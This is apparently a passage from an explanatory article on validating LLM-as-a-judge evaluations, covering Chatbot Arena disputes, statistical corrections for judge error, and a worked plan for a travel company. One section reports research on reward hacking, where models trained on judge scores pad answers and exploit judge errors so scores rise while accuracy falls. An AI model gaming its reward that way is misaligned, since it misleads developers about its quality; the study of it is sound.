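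When the researchers averaged the verdicts over all the instructions, no circles remained among the 20 models they tested, but there were still smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo's answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72% of the time.

Shifts of this size can change the order of models with similar scores. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% kept the same rank every time.

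Comparing every pair of models removes the dependence on one baseline. With length correction, this raised Kendall's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863, which puts four more of the 190 model pairs in the same order as the voters did. The gain is modest for about ten times as many comparisons. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it matches a new model with opponents close to its own level. Adding a model to a ranking of 20 would then take five sets of comparisons instead of 20.

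Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 newer models as baselines on Arena-Hard v2.0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.324 with o3 as the baseline to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B. The strongest model, o3, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts helped little in ranking the rest. A very weak baseline is also uninformative, because nearly every model beats it. The researchers recommend a baseline of middling strength, or comparing all pairs if there are only two or three models.

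The larger problem was that the judge often disagreed with the voters, whichever baseline was used. The average correlation was only 0.480, and comparing all pairs raised it to 0.495. At that level, the judge and the voters put about a quarter of the pairs in opposite orders. Li and colleagues had reported 0.80 for the original Arena-Hard, but with a different judge, prompts and set of models. The newer models may be closer in strength, which would make them harder to rank.

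### Chatbot Arena as the standard

All of these correlations treat Chatbot Arena's ranking as correct. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of its battles and argued that the site gave a few large companies an advantage. Meta, for example, tested 27 private models there before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, that score is partly luck. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

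When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

Arena replied that any company could test private versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points to the best one's rating after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. It also objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the training experiment doesn't show that a model would do better with Chatbot Arena's voters.

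Eleven points could change the order of two models with similar scores, but won't matter between models that are far apart. The training experiment is still a problem for Arena-Hard, even though Arena's objection to it is fair, because a model doubled its win rate by training on data like the benchmark's prompts and nobody checked whether people liked its answers more.

Meta's Llama 4 entry caused a separate dispute. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena (2026) removes a model from the leaderboard if the public release differs from the version it tested.

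Fairer testing wouldn't make the voters more careful. Surge AI, a company that sells human-rated data, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge has a commercial interest in that result, and in the platform's own 2024 study, visitors and experts agreed much more often, 73% to 83% of the time.

Arena now accepts that votes can miss factual errors, and in 2026 it added an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Arena checked more than two million claims and found only a weak correlation between how much people liked a model and how accurate it was. About 87% of the claims in text conversations were true, so an answer with five claims would contain at least one false claim about half the time, if the errors were independent. A benchmark that predicts the votes perfectly could therefore still reward models for confident mistakes.

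### Judge scores as a training reward

Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that if developers used G-Eval's scores to train models, the models might learn to satisfy the judge's criteria instead of the task's. Training on judge scores has since become standard for tasks without a checkable answer, according to *Rubric Dropout* (2026). The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

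*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what can go wrong by splitting the score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose the hiker's post deserves a 7 and gets a 7. A padded version deserves a 6, but the judge favours length and gives it an 8. Training will then push the model towards padding. When a model raises its score by exploiting such errors without improving its answers, researchers call it reward hacking.

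Filtering training data to keep only the answers a judge scores highest selects for the judge's bias as well as for quality. People can also manipulate judges, so a high score is weaker evidence of quality when someone has an incentive to inflate it.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much a better judge helps. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, each with a checklist of weighted criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, others the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on the training, then graded the answers against the same checklists.

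With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of these judgments at the first check and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

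The judges' recurring mistakes were to accept answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion, credit points that an answer never stated, and accept a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but about one-seventh as often.

Training also produced gains outside the training checklists. On HealthBench, which the researchers didn't use for training, the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to the end and reached 0.316. The one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Its training reward was still rising, so a developer watching only the reward wouldn't have known when to stop.

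A panel of three leading models is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

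*Rubric Dropout* tries to make the reward harder to exploit by ignoring a random part of each checklist at every training step. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. The method raised the scores a stronger judge gave the trained models by up to 3% on a difficult version of HealthBench and up to 7% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

### Better checklist scores, worse answers

Even a judge that applies a checklist correctly can reward worse answers if the checklist leaves out something important. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained the medical model with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three judges compared its answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

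The judges also rated both models' answers on seven-point scales without the checklists. Completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The checklists probably encouraged these changes, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something. During training, the model's answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

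Mahmoud and colleagues didn't have people compare the answers, so the three judges may share a preference that human readers don't have. Length bias is an unlikely explanation, though, because it would have favoured the trained model's longer answers. The researchers also ran each training setup only once, so some of the differences between runs could be chance.

A checklist for the Hawaii post could have the same flaw. If it gave points for every attraction and cultural experience, a model could score well with a long, dull list.

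## How human labels validate and correct a judge

Averaging more of a judge's verdicts doesn't remove its biases, so a developer needs outside evidence to measure them, usually human ratings of a small part of the data. But people make mistakes too, which can make a good judge look worse than it is.

### How noisy ratings lower a correlation

On SummEval, G-Eval's published average correlation with the human ratings was 0.514. Noise in those ratings would keep even a perfect judge's correlation below 1.

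The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for this effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge's reliability × human reliability)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the texts. Suppose it is 0.5 for the human ratings and 0.9 for the judge. The highest correlation the judge could reach with the human ratings is then the square root of 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.67. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.514 by 0.67 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.77.

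That looks much better than 0.514, but it depends heavily on the assumed reliability of the human ratings:

| Human reliability | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 |

SummEval's human scores are averages of three experts' ratings, so the correct row is the one for the reliability of the average, which is higher than that of a single rating. If one expert has a reliability of 0.5 and the experts' errors are independent, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75, and the corrected correlation is 0.63.

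The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to people's errors. If both give undeserved credit to long summaries, this shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction magnifies the increase. For example, if the correlation would have been 0.40 without the shared error, the corrected figure should be 0.60, but the formula gives 0.77.

The final ratings by SummEval's experts weren't independent, so their agreement probably overstates their reliability and would make the correction too small. The formula also may not fit the 0.514 exactly, because that figure is an average of rank correlations and Spearman derived the formula for correlations between the scores themselves.

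It's doubtful that a travel post has a true score. Two readers may disagree because one likes hiking and the other is planning a family holiday, and the formula treats this difference in taste as error. Even when the correction is sound, it mainly helps a developer decide whether to work on the judge or collect better human ratings, and it doesn't make any of the judge's scores more accurate.

### Correcting a win rate

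Suppose a judge compares a new assistant with an old one on 1,000 prompts, leaving out ties, and picks the new one 60% of the time. A human check shows that the judge counts 15% of the new assistant's true wins as losses and 20% of its true losses as wins.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both errors with a 1978 formula for imperfect medical tests:

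corrected rate = (reported rate + share of losses recognised − 1) / (share of wins recognised + share of losses recognised − 1)

Here the corrected win rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.65, or 61.5%. To check this, suppose there are 615 true wins and 385 true losses. The judge would report about 523 of the wins correctly and count 77 of the losses as wins, for a total of 600 out of 1,000, which matches the 60% it reported.

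The correction is small because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. For this judge, they cancel exactly when the true win rate is 57%. Lower rates come out too high and higher rates too low, which makes the assistants look more alike than they are. For example, a true 30% becomes 39.5%, and a true 80% becomes 72%.

The error rates are also estimates. If people checked only 100 actual losses, the judge's true accuracy on them could easily be 75% or 85% instead of 80%, and the corrected win rate would be 58.3% or 64.3%. A confidence interval that ignores this uncertainty will be too narrow.

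Lee and colleagues include it in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the reported win rate, n is the number of prompts and θ is the corrected win rate. The judge correctly identifies a share q₁ of wins and a share q₀ of losses, which the developer estimates from m₁ wins and m₀ losses labelled by people. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the next two come from uncertainty in the estimates of q₁ and q₀. Dividing by the denominator, which in this example is 0.65² or about 0.42, more than doubles all three terms.

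With 100 labelled wins and 100 labelled losses, the 95% interval is about 61.5% ± 9.3 percentage points. It would be ± 4.7 points if the judge's error rates were known exactly. Running the judge on an unlimited number of prompts would still leave ± 8.1 points, because more verdicts don't improve the estimates of its error rates.

The developer would have done better to ignore the judge and use only human labels. With 200 randomly chosen comparisons, the interval would have been about ± 6.7 points. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where human labels alone gave a less variable estimate than any of the seven judges they tested. The gap was smaller for stronger judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did better than human labels alone.

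To break even under the formula, a judge that recognises wins and losses equally well must be at least 85.4% accurate on each, even when the two assistants are evenly matched. GPT-4 agreed with human labels at about that rate on MT-Bench when ties were left out.

The correction doesn't require the labelled comparisons to have the same win rate as the new ones, so a developer can reuse labels from an earlier test as long as the judge still makes each kind of mistake at the same rate.

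### When the correction makes a comparison worse

A judge's error rates may not stay the same from one model to the next. Suppose two assistants each play against the same baseline. Assistant A truly wins 60% of the time and assistant B truly wins 62%, but B writes in a plain style that the judge undervalues. The judge recognises only 75% of B's wins and 85% of its losses. A developer who measured the error rates on A's answers and applied them to both would get these results:

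| Assistant | True win rate | Judge's report | Corrected with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| B | 62.0% | 52.2% | 49.5% |

The judge had already ranked the two assistants in the wrong order, and the correction widened the false gap from 6.8 to 10.5 points. Dividing by 0.65 magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two assistants, as well as any real difference in quality.

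*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of reversal in real data. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Fiedler measured each judge's quality with Youden's J, the denominator in the correction formula. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses.

In mathematics, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's. In biology, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. One biology comparison that used shared error rates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

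Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference between them, and confidence intervals for both. Even if the interval for the difference includes zero, that isn't enough to justify sharing error rates, because a small sample may fail to detect a real difference. Checking for a difference also requires labels for every model, which is much of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs.

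### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same human labels. It starts with people's verdicts on a random sample of comparisons, then uses the judge to check whether that sample happened to be unusually favourable:

estimate = human win rate on the sample + λ × (judge's win rate on the other comparisons − judge's win rate on the sample)

Suppose people prefer the new assistant in 63% of 200 sampled comparisons. The judge prefers it in 61% of the same 200 and 60% of 1,000 others. The judge's results suggest that the sample was one point too favourable to the new assistant, so the estimate should be slightly below 63%. The weight λ sets how much of this adjustment to apply. A λ of 0 leaves the estimate at 63%, and a λ of 1 lowers it by the full point to 62%. For the judge in this example, the best value is about 0.53, which gives 62.5%.

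The judge can be biased without biasing this estimate, because its bias affects both of its win rates equally and cancels out in the subtraction. That holds only if the sample is random. If people had labelled only the hardest prompts, the difference between the judge's two win rates would no longer measure luck, and Lee and colleagues show that the original version of the method then becomes biased. Their own correction can tolerate a sample with a different win rate, but at the cost of a wider interval:

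| Method, with 200 human labels | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, corrected for error rates | ± 9.3 points |
| Human labels alone | ± 6.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 5.4 points |

The last method gives about the same precision as 306 human labels alone. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, that number would rise to 343.

### The limit on label savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how large this saving can be. The most a judge can do is multiply the value of each human label by:

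1 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's individual verdicts and the human ones. In the example r² is 0.42, so the multiplier is 1.71.

Their main result is that the multiplier can't exceed 2 when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. "No better" means that the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. A developer who needs 400 human labels without a judge will still need at least 200 with such a judge. The proof assumes that every verdict is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the method is unbiased and doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the prompt.

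To see why the limit is so low, suppose a model gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and the judge is also right about 90 of the 100. Even if the judge catches all ten bad answers, it must have wrongly rejected ten good ones. A rejected answer is then as likely to be good as bad, and the multiplier is 1.8.

High agreement alone doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves a random 90% of its answers will agree with the truth 82% of the time and report the correct success rate, but its verdicts will contain no information about which answers are right. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points. Its raw verdicts can therefore rank two models in the wrong order when their true scores differ by less than 30 points.

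Comparing the judge with the model makes most sense for questions with right answers. When two assistants compete, the model's score is its win rate, which depends on its opponent as well as its ability. The theorem doesn't apply to the example judge, because its 83% agreement with people is higher than the assistant's 61.5% win rate, but the multiplier is still below 2. If a judge agreed with people 90% of the time on evenly matched assistants, the multiplier would be about 2.8. Agreement of 90% is hard to reach when the labels are single votes, because people on MT-Bench agreed with each other only about 81% of the time.

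In practice, the savings multiplier rarely exceeded 2. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it stayed below 2 for all six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, using its probabilities instead of its final verdicts raised the multiplier. The multiplier slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B as well, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. This suggests another use for G-Eval's expected score.

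Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, it is easy to check whether every sentence in a travel post starts with A, even though writing a good post that way is difficult. There is no similarly easy check for whether the post is engaging.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

All of these corrections need a true verdict for each item. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. But even one reader may find two verdicts equally reasonable, for instance because "engaging" could mean vivid or useful.

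Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when raters must pick one verdict even if they would accept more than one. Suppose 65% of readers say the hiker's post is engaging and 35% say it isn't. Each reader may accept only the answer they gave. Alternatively, 50% may accept only "yes", 20% may accept only "no", and 30% may accept both and choose at random. Both cases produce the same votes, but in the second, 80% of readers would accept "yes".

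The difference affects how a judge should treat borderline texts. A publisher who wants to reject any post that readers could reasonably find dull needs to know what share of them would accept "no". Here that share is either 35% or 50%, and the votes can't show which.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every verdict they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. They tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including the fluency and coherence of SummEval summaries. A judge chosen by its agreement with forced choices, where raters must pick one verdict, sometimes performed as much as 31% worse than the judge their method selected. In one comparison on fluency, the judge chosen by a common measure of agreement misestimated the share of fluent summaries by an extra 28 percentage points.

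However, people had given only forced choices on these tasks. Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets by varying how often a rater who chose one verdict would also have accepted the other. They took the range of plausible values from the LLM judges, which did give response sets. The results show how wrong the usual method could be, but they don't measure its actual error with human raters.

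The easiest remedy is to write clearer instructions. Adding a "maybe" or "tie" option and explaining when to use it can remove much of the ambiguity. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets. If a developer already has forced-choice ratings, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of rating for a small subset of items. In their simulations, about 100 items were enough to get results close to those from full response sets.

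### Can the judge replace a rater?

When annotators disagree, a developer can test whether the judge predicts the group's verdicts as well as one of its members does. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test (2025) leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the judge agrees more with the remaining annotators. The judge gets a small allowance because it costs less than a person. It passes if a statistical test shows that, with this allowance, it does at least as well as half or more of the annotators.

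Leaving the person out avoids the problem with MT-Bench's majority figures, which seem to have included each person's own vote. But the test compares the judge only with the annotators who took part. If they are careless, the judge may pass easily, and if they all overlook false claims, the test won't penalize a judge that overlooks them too.

The validation protocol in *Reliability without Validity* answers a different question. It has five steps:

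1. Report kappa or a similar measure alongside raw agreement.
2. Show each pair in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored replies.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10.

These steps can eliminate bad judges before anyone pays for new labels, but they don't require human ratings from the developer's own task. A judge can do well on public benchmarks and still do poorly on a particular kind of writing, as G-Eval did with the pep talks in the to-do app. Repeating runs at temperature 0 can also hide how close a decision was.

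Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, adapt a method from educational testing. An item response model estimates a pupil's ability separately from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here the text takes the place of the pupil, and each version of the judge's prompt takes the place of a question. The model estimates the probability that a text will receive a score of at least k:

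probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The text's estimated quality is θ, and βₖ is the quality at which the probability of getting at least a score of k reaches 50%. α determines how steeply the probability rises around that point. If α is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 1, a text with a quality of 0 has a 12% chance of getting at least a 4, and a text with a quality of 2 has an 88% chance.

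Choi and colleagues applied this method to G-Eval on SummEval and Topical-Chat, among other tests, using seven models as judges. They compared the original prompt with versions that contained typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. A judge passes the first phase if at least 70% of the variation in its quality estimates reflects differences between texts rather than uncertainty, and a measure of how much its scoring differs between prompt versions stays below 10%.

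This is more informative than repeating one prompt, because it separates a judge that is sensitive to wording from one whose scores are too noisy to use. But the model estimates quality from the judge's own scores, so a judge that consistently rewarded length could pass, and θ would then measure length.

The second phase checks whether the judge's quality estimates have a similar range and distribution to estimates from human ratings. Neither check compares the estimates text by text, so a judge could give the right set of values to the wrong texts and still do well. A developer would also need a measure such as rank correlation to detect this.

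### A plan for one writing task

Suppose a travel company wants to know whether a new version of its assistant writes more engaging posts than the old one. A sensible measure is how often the company's own readers prefer the new version's post, counting a tie as half a win. Readers and the judge should receive the same instructions, which should define "engaging" and explain when to call a tie.

Next, the company chooses a judge and a prompt, using about 100 reader ratings that it won't reuse in the final test. If it tries ten prompts and keeps the one that best matches those ratings, some of the match will be luck. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this step by generating several possible criteria, combining them with existing metrics and weighting them to fit fewer than 100 human ratings.

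Their results also show why the company needs fresh labels afterwards. On travel plans, the closest of their five tasks to this one, the Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.365 with Qwen3-32B as the judge and −0.034 with GPT-4o-mini. Both figures are uncertain because the dataset had only 72 plans, but a company that assumed the method would work with any judge could have ended up with a useless metric.

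Before the main test, the company should edit some posts to see how the judge's scores change. Ryan and colleagues measure sensitivity, the share of deliberately worsened texts that receive a lower score, and stability, how little the scores change when a rewrite preserves quality. For the Hawaii post, a worse version might replace the lava field at dawn with a generic beach, while an equivalent one might only swap a few words for synonyms. A padded version would test for length bias. The company should also run each comparison in both orders.

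For the main test, both versions of the assistant answer 1,200 prompts, and the judge compares every pair of answers. The company picks 200 prompts at random and shows each pair to one reader, in random order and without the judge's verdict. One vote per pair is enough to estimate the average reader's preference, and spreading votes over more prompts usually gives a more precise result than collecting several votes per prompt.

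One vote per pair can't show how much readers disagree, so three readers should also judge the same 50 pairs and mark every verdict they find reasonable. The company can use these pairs for a small version of the alternative annotator test. If most readers accept either post, a win rate near 50% may mean the two versions are equally good, rather than that readers have strong but opposing tastes.

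Suppose the results match the earlier example, with 63% from the readers and 61% and 60% from the judge. Prediction-powered inference gives 62.5%, with a margin of about 5.4 points. The interval runs from about 57% to 68%, so readers probably prefer the new version. The company should report this estimate with the readers' own figure, the judge's raw figure and the number of labels.

If the interval had included 50%, collecting more votes would have helped more than running the judge again. Unlimited verdicts from the judge would reduce the margin only from 5.4 to 5.1 points, while doubling both the votes and the prompts would reduce it to about 3.9. If the r² between the judge's verdicts and the readers' votes were only 0.1, the judge would save about one label in ten, and the company might prefer to rely on readers alone.

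Accuracy needs a separate test because readers may enjoy a post with factual errors, such as one that places Honolulu on Maui. Someone with a guidebook should label the factual errors in a sample of posts, and the company should measure how many of them the judge catches.

The judge's errors may change if the company adds a third version of the assistant, switches to another judge or rewrites the judging prompt. After any of these changes, the company should collect a new random sample of human votes before relying on the judge's verdicts.
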